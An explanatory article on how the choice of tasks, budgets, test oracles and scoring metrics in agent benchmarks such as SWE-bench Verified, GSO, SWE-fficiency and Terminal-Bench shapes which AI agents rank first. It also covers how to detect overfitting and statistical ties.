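# How the design of an evaluation decides which AI agents rank first, and how to find overfitting to it

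## What an evaluation fixes before any agent runs

An AI agent is a system that acts over several steps with tools, and today it is usually a large language model with software around it. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) notes that even a thermostat qualifies under the traditional definition of an agent, an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it, and instead treats systems as more or less agentic. A model by itself only produces text, so software called a harness or scaffold gives it instructions, executes the commands it writes and returns the output. Because an evaluation tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, the same model in two different harnesses counts as two agents.

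A benchmark is a set of tasks with a procedure for scoring attempts at them, and a leaderboard is a table that ranks agents by their benchmark scores. Developers quote leaderboards when they release a model, and companies consult them when choosing which agent to pay for. Most of these readers care about some other body of work, such as the bugs in their own company's software, rather than the benchmark's own tasks. Whether a ranking also holds for that other work, called the target distribution, depends a good deal on decisions the benchmark's builders made before any agent ran.

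### One task, from instruction to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of software repairs, illustrates those decisions. Its creators started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. A year later, 93 software developers screened a large sample of these for unclear instructions and unfair tests, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting subset of 500 tasks.

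One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of the project from before the fix, but not the tests. It looks for the fault, edits the code and produces a patch, which is a list of lines to change.

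The evaluator's software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human repair. One of them checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the input in the report. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human repair, so if one fails, the agent broke something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, so the `kernS` bug is worth 0.2 points.

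On 1 September 2026, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, since archived, ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2%. All ran in the same harness. On a full set of 500 tasks, the gap between first and third is four tasks.

### The four choices

The **task distribution** is the population of tasks that a test samples, with the weight that each kind of task gets. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the web framework Django supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that about 90% of all the tasks are repairs an experienced engineer could finish in under an hour. They attribute the small size of the tasks to the filtering, which selected merged changes that also touch the tests. Such changes tend to be small, isolated bug fixes. Filtering can therefore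 determine the weights without anyone choosing them. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives scores on 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's machines, and notes that the developer's own figure for GPT-5 was based on 477.

**Evaluation horizon and budget.** The evaluation horizon covers how long an agent runs and how far anyone follows the consequences of its work. On SWE-bench it ends with the patch and one run of the tests; nobody checks whether the new code makes next month's repair harder. The budget is the time, tokens or money that the agent may spend within that horizon. The developers of SWE-agent, an early harness, capped each run at $4. A cap can decide the result by itself. When the team behind Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of jobs at the command line,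 revised its 89 tasks, it found eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. (The research organisation METR publishes a "50% time horizon", which has a similar name but measures ability: it is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.)

The **oracle** decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a test suite, a reference answer, a human reviewer or another model acting as judge. An oracle can reject a correct solution, or it can accept a wrong one, which is called a false pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example of a false pass from SymPy. When the user had switched automatic evaluation off, a faulty check treated real coordinates as imaginary and stopped SymPy from creating a point in the plane. The human developer fixed the check.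 The agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which also let through points with imaginary coordinates, and the benchmark's tests still passed the patch.

A false fail is a correct solution that the oracle rejects. One task in the original SWE-bench is based on a report that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a certain setting. The hidden test passes only if the solution gives a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for that reason.

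The **metric** is the rule that turns the oracle's verdicts into a score. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that judge each task and metrics that aggregate the judgments. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt, independent of the others, and gets three attempts at a task. It has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends the at-least-one metric for tools where a single success is enough and the all-attempts metric for agents whose customers expect the same result every time.

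In symbols, let *D* be the task distribution, *b* the budget (with the horizon understood), *O* the oracle and *M* the metric. An agent *a* works on tasks *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ drawn from *D* and leaves an attempt *x*(*a*, *t*ᵢ, *b*) at each. The oracle returns a verdict *v*ᵢ = *O*(*t*ᵢ, *x*(*a*, *t*ᵢ, *b*)), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the score is

S(*a*) = *M*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ).

For the percentage resolved, *M* is the plain average times 100. If tasks of kind *k* make up a share *w*ₖ of the distribution and the agent passes a percentage *p*ₖ of them, its expected score is the weighted sum Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

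The *n* tasks are only a sample from *D*, so conclusions about them may not hold for *D*. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. It notes that some pairs of language models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the population. The target distribution may differ from the *n* tasks even more than *D* does. A developer can raise *S* without improving the agent on the target distribution, which is one form of overfitting.

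The formula also shows which decisions can be changed without running the agents again. *D* and *b* shape the attempts, while *O* and *M* are applied to attempts that already exist. Terminal-Bench's version numbers distinguish these two kinds of change. If the tasks, the prompts or the agent's resources change, everybody has to rerun the agents, but if a checker is corrected, the stored work only has to be regraded. A new metric takes even less work, since anyone who has the table of verdicts can recompute the score.

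### How far two rankings agree

Researchers measure how much a design change alters a ranking with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (order reversed) to 1 (same order). For example, the order of four agents changed between two versions of Terminal-Bench. On version 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.8%, Grok 4.5 79.3%, Opus 4.8 78.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra 78.4%. On the harder version 3.0, they scored 33.8%, 17.8%, 21.1% and 20.8%, respectively. Fable stayed first, Grok fell from second to fourth, and Opus and Terra each moved up a place.

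Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Four of the six pairs made by the four agents keep their order and two (Grok with Opus, Grok with Terra) swap, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the number of places each agent moves. The agents move 0, 2, 1 and 1 places, so the squares sum to 6 and the coefficient is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

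Both numbers exaggerate how much the ranking changed. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, and the three agents that changed places were within one point of each other on version 2.1, which is less than the weight of a single task. Four agents is also a very small sample. Adding the other two models in the same comparison, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, raises Kendall's coefficient to 0.6 and Spearman's to 0.77. A common use of rank correlation is to check whether a cheaper subset of tasks ranks agents as the full benchmark does. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), most methods of choosing the subset reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.99 in good conditions, but random selection fell as low as 0.54 in bad ones.

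### Three agents and five rankings

This invented example changes one choice at a time. Three agents face short and long tasks, with one hour per task and a test suite as the oracle. Agent A passes 90% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. B passes 70% and 40%, and C passes 60% and 30%. If short tasks make up 80% of the tasks, A scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76. The other scores are calculated the same way. The last column gives Kendall's correlation between each row's ranking and the top row's.

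| What changes | A | B | C | Order | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 80% short tasks, one hour, tests, average | 76 | 64 | 54 | A, B, C | 1 |
| Task distribution: 40% short tasks | 48 | 52 | 42 | B, A, C | 0.33 |
| Metric: the worse of the two pass rates | 20 | 40 | 30 | B, C, A | −0.33 |
| Budget: eight hours | 78 | 88 | 54 | B, A, C | 0.33 |
| Oracle: human reviewers | 38 | 38.4 | 48.6 | C, B, A | −1 |

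The task distribution decides whether A or B ranks first. A scores 20 points higher than B on short tasks and 20 points lower on long ones, so they tie when half the tasks are short, and A leads when more than half are. When less than a quarter are short, A also falls below C. C ranks below B under any mix because B scores higher on both kinds of task.

The metric in the third row suits a buyer who needs an agent for both kinds of work and cannot accept poor performance on either. The pass rates are the same as in the top row, but agent A drops from first to last.

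With eight hours per task, A improves only on long tasks, from 20% to 30%. B reaches 90% on short tasks and doubles its rate on long ones to 80%, while C gains nothing. An evaluator who had only the one-hour results would have had no reason to expect B to improve so much and C not at all.

The bottom row keeps the original task mix and one-hour limit but adds human reviewers, who check the attempts that passed the tests. They accept 50% of A's passes, 60% of B's and 90% of C's, on short and long tasks alike. This reverses the ranking. C now scores 54% on short tasks and 27% on long ones, higher than A and B on both, so it would lead at any mix. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a real review of this kind, in which four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified judged patches written by agents. The invented reviewers only reject passes,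 but real ones might also accept correct solutions that a faulty test had failed, which would raise some scores.

### Where the choices cannot matter

Changing the task weights or the metric cannot reverse every ranking. At one hour, B leads C on both short and long tasks, so no mix of the two can put C ahead. More generally, *p*(*a*, *t*) is the chance that agent *a* passes task *t* at a given budget and under a given oracle, and *w*ₜ is the nonnegative weight on that task. The difference between B's and C's expected scores is the sum of *w*ₜ(*p*(B, *t*) − *p*(C, *t*)). If *p*(B, *t*) ≥ *p*(C, *t*) for every task, no term in that sum is negative, whatever weights the designer picks. The worse-of-two metric cannot reverse the order either, nor can any rule that depends only on pass rates and never lowers a score when a pass rate rises.

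For the order to survive a change of budget or oracle, B must also be at least as good under the new conditions. C's jump to first place under human reviewers is consistent with this, since B's advantage on every kind of task held only under the test suite. If one agent is at least as good as another on every task, at every budget and under every oracle, no reweighting can reverse their order. This argument concerns true pass rates, so luck in a small sample can still swap two agents that are close. It also assumes that the metric measures only success. Kapoor and colleagues found coding agents with nearly the same accuracy whose costs differed by almost a factor of 100, and a score that penalizes cost can rank a cheaper, slightly weaker agent first.

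It is hard for one agent to beat another on every task, and an average can hide the tasks where it loses. In one of the original SWE-bench experiments, which told the models which files to edit, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks and the smaller SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91. Jimenez and colleagues report that Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks SWE-Llama solved, which leaves roughly 53 that only SWE-Llama solved. A test that gave enough weight to tasks like those would have ranked SWE-Llama first. Some of the mismatch may be luck, since both models failed more than 95% of the benchmark. Still, their results differed on well over 100 tasks while their totals differed by only 19, and in such cases the designer's choices decide which model ranks first.

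## How task results are combined into one score

The metric is the easiest of the four choices to test, because a new metric can be computed from existing runs. SWE-bench records only passes and fails, but many benchmarks also record quantities, such as how much faster the agent made a program or what share of the required steps it completed. Some ways of averaging these quantities give a bad result far more weight than other ways do, so the choice of average can change which agent ranks first.

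### What each average rewards

In this invented example, three agents each rewrite five programs to run faster. A result of 1 means the agent's version runs as fast as an expert's, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Agent | Five results | Arithmetic mean | Median | Harmonic mean | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
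| R | 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

R ranks first by arithmetic mean. A gain of 0.1 counts equally on every task, so R's two outstanding results make up for its three mediocre ones.

The median is the middle result. It ranks Q first because Q's failure on one program leaves the median at 1. Almost half of an agent's results could be zero without affecting the median. It describes performance on a typical task, but it is nearly useless for pass/fail results, where it is almost always 0 or 1.

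The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the results. For Q that is 5/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 0.36, and the one bad result contributes 10 of the 14 in that sum. P comes first because it has no bad result. If an agent slightly improves a result *x*, the harmonic mean rises in proportion to 1/*x*², so the same small improvement raises the mean 100 times as much at 0.1 as at 1. The worst-case score depends only on the lowest result, so P leads again.

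A weighted composite combines different kinds of measurement, such as correctness and speed, and its weights set how much gain in one makes up for a loss in another. If correctness has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, an agent can offset a loss of 3 points in correctness with a gain of 7 points in speed. Some designers multiply the components instead of adding them, so a zero on any component makes the whole score zero.

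### Two benchmarks of code speed

GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether agents can make real software projects run faster without breaking them. Both compare the agent's patch with a reference patch written by the project's own developers. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited the public results of both as of 30 April 2026. Eight submissions appeared on both leaderboards, and each paired a different model with the same harness, OpenHands.

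GSO counts the correct patches that are at least as fast as the reference patch:

OPT@1 = 100 × (number of such patches) / *N*.

With *N* = 102 tasks, each success is worth 0.98 points. A correct patch that is slightly slower than the reference earns nothing.

SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and gives partial credit. For each task *i* it divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup to get a speedup ratio, SRᵢ. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with a floor of 0.001:

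HM = *N* / Σ 1/max(SRᵢ, 0.001).

Both speedups are relative to the same original program, so 1/SRᵢ is the running time of the agent's version divided by that of the reference version. A task on which the agent matches the reference adds 1 to the sum. If the agent's version is ten times faster than the reference, the task adds 0.1, which is 0.9 less. A task with SRᵢ at the floor adds 1,000.

An agent can be scored as nearly a thousand times slower than an expert without slowing anything down, because the published results treat an incorrect patch as if the agent had changed nothing. If the reference patch made a program 700 times faster, an agent that fails that task gets a ratio of 1/700. The penalty for a failure therefore depends on how much the expert improved that program.

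The table gives each model's rank with its score in brackets. The last column shows how the SWE-fficiency ranking changes if the floor is 0.5.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.001 | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (41.18) | 3 (0.1553) | 1 (0.952) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 (27.45) | 4 (0.1482) | 2 (0.944) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 (26.47) | 1 (0.2250) | 3 (0.904) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 (18.63) | 7 (0.1024) | 4 (0.888) |
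| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (14.71) | 5 (0.1162) | 7 (0.767) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 (9.80) | 6 (0.1056) | 6 (0.818) |
| GPT-5 | 7 (6.86) | 2 (0.1571) | 5 (0.867) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 (3.92) | 8 (0.0313) | 8 (0.613) |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.45. Five of those nine pairs include GPT-5, because it ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. Some GSO ranks depend on small differences, such as the one task that separates GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

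The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the metric may not explain all of the mismatch. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues rescored the recorded results from both benchmarks using the same rule. With GSO's rule, the disagreements fell from nine pairs to six and the correlation rose to 0.76. With the harmonic mean, the disagreements rose to 11 pairs and the correlation fell to 0.24. The metric therefore accounts for part of the mismatch, and the rest comes from the tasks and the agents' luck on them.

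### One failure in 498 tasks

On SWE-fficiency, a single task at the floor can decide which of two agents ranks higher. For example, one hypothetical agent matches the reference patch's speed on 497 tasks and hits the floor on the remaining one. The reciprocals of its task scores sum to 497 + 1,000 = 1,497, so its overall score is 498/1,497 = 0.33. A second agent reaches half the reference speed on every task. Its reciprocals sum to 498 × 2 = 996, so it scores 498/996 = 0.50 and ranks higher.

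GSO's rule would give 99.8% to the agent with one failure and 0% to the agent that is always at half speed. Neither this rule nor the harmonic mean ranks the two agents sensibly for every purpose. GSO's rule gives no credit for 498 useful optimizations, and the harmonic mean can let one failure outweigh 497 successes, but only if the failure's ratio is below about 1/499. At the higher floor of 0.5, the failure adds only 2 to the sum of reciprocals, and the agent that fails once scores 0.998.

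The real submissions contain such failures. In each submission, the ten worst of the 498 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines the score, compared with 2% if all tasks had equal weight. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first even though a single task, with a ratio of 0.00134, made up 33.6% of its sum. If it had also scored at the floor on a task where it matched the reference, its score would have dropped from 0.225 to about 0.155 and it would have ranked third. The sums for GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which ranked second to fourth, differ by only about 190, less than a fifth of what one floor-level failure adds.

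Chen and colleagues picked 0.5 as an alternative floor so that the largest penalty would match the largest reward. An agent that beats the reference can save at most one unit on a task, and with a floor of 0.5 it can lose at most one extra unit. Switching to this floor changes the rank of six of the eight models and the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. GPT-5 drops from second to fifth. It beat the reference on 228 tasks, against 258 for Opus 4.6, so its second place came from fewer or milder extreme failures rather than better typical performance.

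Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right constant, but the last column of the table agrees with GSO on the order of 25 of the 28 pairs of models. The other three pairs are all among Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. The two benchmarks have different tasks and give different kinds of credit, yet they rank the models almost identically once no single task can dominate either score. Eight models provide only weak evidence, but this result suggests that the official rankings disagree mainly because of the size of the maximum penalty.

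### Reference patches on other machines

Both formulas compare the agent with the reference patch, so they also depend on that patch being reliably fast. Chen and colleagues reran 740 reference patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. They used four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors from different generations, and ran everything three times on each type.

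Each benchmark has its own rule for which reference patches are good enough to base a task on. GSO normally requires the patch to make the program at least 1.2 times as fast. SWE-fficiency requires the reduction in running time to exceed twice the standard deviation of the measurements taken after the patch. Only 39 of GSO's 102 reference patches met their benchmark's rule in all 12 runs, compared with 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency and 11 of 140 for SWE-Perf.

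This test is strict, since one bad run out of 12 disqualifies a patch. If a patch only has to beat the original program every time, 91 of the GSO patches and 470 of the SWE-fficiency patches pass. Most of the GSO patches that fail the stricter test therefore still help, but sometimes miss the required margin. SWE-Perf does worse, with only 48 patches that always beat the original. Its measurements are less noisy than those of the other two benchmarks, but its median reference patch changes the running time by only 0.03%, which is far too little to detect.

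Small timing errors near the reference speed affect GSO more than SWE-fficiency. Suppose a change of machine moves an agent from 2% faster than the reference to 2% slower on one task. On GSO, the agent loses the whole task, which is worth 0.98 points. Under SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean, the task's contribution rises from 0.98 to 1.02 in a sum that runs to thousands. SWE-fficiency is more sensitive to a few very bad results.

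### Scores with several components

A harmonic mean does not always make a ranking fragile. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested 13 agents on 97 tasks modelled on quality control in industry. An agent analyses factory data step by step and has to stop or change course when a check fails, for example when the measuring instrument turns out to be unreliable. The score for a task is

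*R* = H(*r*, *p*, *f*, *a*) × (1 − *U*) × *I*.

*H* is the harmonic mean of four components, each between 0 and 1: the share of required analyses that the agent ran (*r*), how far it avoided unnecessary ones (*p*), the accuracy of its numbers (*f*), and the share of its decisions about whether to continue that were correct (*a*). *U* is a penalty for violating statistical assumptions. *I* is 0 if the agent used data that the test withheld, and 1 otherwise.

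In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to assess whether circuit board inspectors were reliable. It ran every required analysis and got the numbers right, so it scored 1 on both *r* and *f*. But it analysed the inspectors' data even after finding that they were unreliable, so it scored 0.5 for decisions and 0.333 for avoiding unnecessary work. The harmonic mean of the four scores is 4/(1 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.571. An arithmetic mean would have given 0.708, and the minimum 0.333.

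These differences on single tasks hardly affect the ranking. Peng and colleagues recalculated it with ten other ways of combining the same components, including arithmetic and geometric means, the minimum, and heavier or lighter penalties. All ten kept the same top three, no agent moved more than two places, and the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98. Even when they scored only the decisions, the leader stayed first and the correlation was 0.90, although some agents moved three places.

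Much of the contrast with SWE-fficiency comes from where each benchmark applies the harmonic mean. DMAIC-Bench applies it within each task, then takes the ordinary average across tasks. Since a task's score lies between 0 and 1, failing one task completely can lower an agent's overall score by at most 1/97. SWE-fficiency applies the harmonic mean across tasks, where one result can be a thousand times smaller than another.

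*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) counts a task as failed if the agent fails any one check, however well it does on the others. The benchmark has 555 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer in one of nine business areas, such as retail, travel or payments. Each task has a list of checks on what the agent did, what it told the customer and what the company's records look like afterwards. Each check is scored 0 or 1, and the task's result is the product of these scores.

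In one recorded case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process a $15.50 payment and award 155 loyalty points. It did so and reported the points correctly. When the customer pressed for details, it processed the whole payment again, which left the customer with 310 points. The checks on actions, arguments, order and reply all passed, and only the check on the final records failed. An average over the five kinds of check would have given the agent 80%, even though it charged the customer twice.

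Other changes to the CRM-Agent-Bench metric have little effect on the overall ranking. The standard score counts every task equally, so customer support, with 125 tasks, weighs about six times as much as marketing, with 21. If all nine areas count equally instead, none of the 16 systems moves more than two places, and the rank correlation is about 0.97. Systems move further when a score covers only some of the tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B ranks twelfth overall but first in customer support, and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from joint fifth overall to second on hard tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks first on five of the six measures that Banerjee and colleagues compare and third on the other, customer support.

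### Several tries at the same task

The at-least-one and all-attempts metrics for repeated tries have standard names:

- pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries.
- pass^*k* is the share of tasks on which it succeeds in all *k* tries.

If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a given task on each try and its tries are independent, then over *k* tries it has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of succeeding at least once and *p*^*k* of succeeding every time. The benchmark averages each of these chances separately over all tasks, which gives two metrics. They are equal when *k* = 1.

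Suppose agent X always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent Y has a 75% chance of solving each task.

| Tries (*k*) | X, either metric | Y, pass@*k* | Y, pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 94% | 56% |
| 3 | 60% | 98% | 42% |
| 8 | 60% | nearly 100% | 10% |

Y leads when each agent gets one try. On pass@*k* its lead grows with every further try, but on pass^*k* it falls behind X at the second try. A buyer with an easy way to recognize a good attempt, such as a reliable test suite, can run Y several times and keep the attempt that works. If nobody checks the output, extra tries don't help, and X is attractive because the buyer can learn which tasks it handles.

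The single-try score depends only on the average of *p*, so it cannot distinguish these situations. Pass@*k* and pass^*k* also depend on how *p* varies from task to task. If two agents have the same average, but one always solves some tasks and never solves the others, that agent will have the higher pass^*k* and the lower pass@*k*.

Real agents fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always passing or failing the same tasks. Over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 85.5% of tasks on average. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 63% of them in all three rounds. It solved 78.2%, so its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Luck still played some part, because the outcome changed on 30 tasks between the second and third rounds, even though it passed 480 in each.

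Switching from average success to pass^3 appears to change the CRM-Agent-Bench ranking about as much as running the same test again. Gemini stays first and Claude Opus 5 falls from second to sixth, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across all 16 systems. Banerjee and colleagues compared rankings from separate rounds under the same metric and found correlations from 0.87 to 0.93. Three weak systems that score far below the others raise all these correlations. Without them, the correlation between the two metrics is about 0.85, and the correlations between rounds range from about 0.76 to 0.88.

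The choice between pass@3 and pass^3 matters more on DMAIC-Bench, where a success means getting every decision in a task right. GLM-5.3-Flash is joint first on pass@3, with at least one success on 36 of the 97 tasks, but eighth on pass^3, because it succeeded all three times on only 19. Claude Fable 5.1 rises from joint ninth on pass@3, with 28 tasks, to second on pass^3, with 23. GPT-6 Astra rises from fifth to first. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.57. However, just four tasks separate second place from eighth on pass^3, so a repeat of the experiment could easily change the order in the middle of the table.

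The at-least-once idea can also be applied across different agents. For each of 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency whose reference patches held up on every machine, Chen and colleagues checked whether any of ten public submissions matched the reference. At least one did on 384 tasks. Among the GSO tasks in this set, the count was 30 of 39 (77%), whereas the best single submission scores 41% on the full GSO benchmark. A team of agents could get much of this gain, because anyone can time the competing patches and keep the fastest correct one. On the nine GSO tasks where no submission matched the reference, the best patch typically reached 85% of the reference's speedup.

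### Who needs a severe penalty

Chen and colleagues accept that a strong penalty for the worst results suits some users. One is a company that pays for its own computing and deploys an agent's patches without review. Suppose each of its 498 programs would take one hour after an expert had optimized it. With the agent that matches the expert except for one floor-level failure, 497 programs take one hour each and one takes 1,000 hours, a total of 1,497 hours. With the agent that always reaches half the expert's speed, the total is 996 hours. The harmonic mean ranks the second agent higher, which is correct for this company.

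But that result depends on the programs taking equally long after optimization. If they all take an hour before optimization instead, a failed patch leaves one program at an hour, so it can add at most an hour to the total. The median reference patch on SWE-fficiency cuts the running time by about 56%. If every reference patch did the same, the total would be about 220 hours with the agent that fails once and about 438 with the half-speed agent, so the company should prefer the agent that fails once. To know whether the severe penalty applies to them, users have to check where their own computing time goes.

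Severe penalties also suit work in which a failure does damage beyond the task itself. For example, mistakenly charging a customer's card a second time costs a company more than it earned from the first charge. For an agent that moves money or changes customer records without supervision, strict checks and pass^*k* are closer to what the company cares about than an average success rate. For a programmer who tests and reads every patch before accepting it, the median speed or the share of tasks that reach the reference is more informative, because a bad patch wastes some time but leaves the old code in place.

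Users who need a severe penalty for disastrous results also need more data than SWE-fficiency's leaderboard provides. When ten tasks determine most of the score, the ranking depends mostly on about ten results per agent, and a second run might produce different failures. These users would need a benchmark with many more tasks on which disastrous results are possible, and several attempts at each.

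## Pass marks, partial credit and ties at the top

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query against a limit, but the score only records whether it passed. An agent that barely meets the limit gets the same credit as one whose query is ten times faster. An agent that narrowly misses it gets zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

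A pass mark therefore hides differences among failed attempts and among successful ones. As agents improve, more of their differences lie above the mark, where the score doesn't show them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks to see how much this matters. They conclude that benchmarks often stop separating the best agents because of how they are scored, even though the same tasks could still separate them.

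### Which agents are statistically tied

Dong and colleagues sort agents into tiers, groups that a benchmark cannot separate statistically. They start with the top agent and go down the ranking. An agent joins the current tier unless it scores significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and among so many comparisons a few differences would look significant by luck. To allow for this, they shuffle the agents' names within each task many times to see how large the biggest difference tends to be among equally good agents. They judge the real differences against that result, which keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

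On 1 September 2026, the top ten agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard formed a single tier. Their scores were just under 80%, because newer models are on the Vals AI leaderboard instead. The ten spanned 3.6 points, no two neighbours were more than 1.4 points apart, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. It can separate agents that do differ. When Dong and colleagues picked ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, the test put each in its own tier. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and three tiers.

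The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form one tier. The top ten on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, form two tiers, but no two neighbours in the ranking can be separated there either.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared July results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard task by task. All of the top ten solved the same 285 tasks and none solved 51 others, which leaves 164 tasks that could affect their order. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, and 378 of those were the same.

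Among the top thirty agents, neighbours in the ranking typically differ by one task in total but get different results on 61 tasks. Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only those 61 tasks to check whether one agent solved more of them than chance would explain. A one-task gap means a split of 31 to 30. Significance at the usual 5% level requires a split of about 39 to 22, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

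Agents further apart in the ranking are easier to separate. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly by the same test, but only 41 do after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neighbours can also differ significantly on a larger benchmark with a wider range of agents. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

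A statistical tie does not show that two agents are equally good. A test that requires a gap of 6.3 points would usually miss a real difference of two points. The number of tiers also depends on the rule used to separate them. Liu and colleagues divide the top thirty into three tiers without the correction and two with it. Dong and colleagues use a stricter test and put 23 agents in the top tier.

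### How much the tests' own errors add

All of these comparisons assume that the benchmark's verdicts are correct. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top thirty agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and 2,184 of these failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

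Dong and colleagues used the strengthened tests to estimate the error for each agent on the current leaderboard. The tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2%. If every agent lost the same share of its passes, the order would stay the same. But the shares vary by about 2 points, more than chance would produce, and neighbouring agents' scores are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so the order could change.

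The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not tied. Dong and colleagues also deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, and that reversed about 8 pairs too. The order of neighbours was therefore mostly noise both before and after the correction.

Better tests do help identify the leading group. After the correction, the top tier shrinks from 23 agents to five. The 18 agents that drop out are still almost indistinguishable, with only one separable pair out of 153. This analysis assumes the strengthened tests are right, and it reveals little about false fails, which nobody has published agent by agent. In Dong and colleagues' simulations of false fails, neighbouring agents were rarely separable.

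### When most agents beat the reference

More tasks and better tests would reduce these errors, but they would not give an agent credit for work far better than the pass mark requires. A low pass mark can therefore hide differences between agents. ALE-Bench, for example, consists of 40 programming contests in which contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem such as scheduling or routing. Its official score is the agent's contest performance, which separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Nearly half of all runs beat that contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten models became a single tier.

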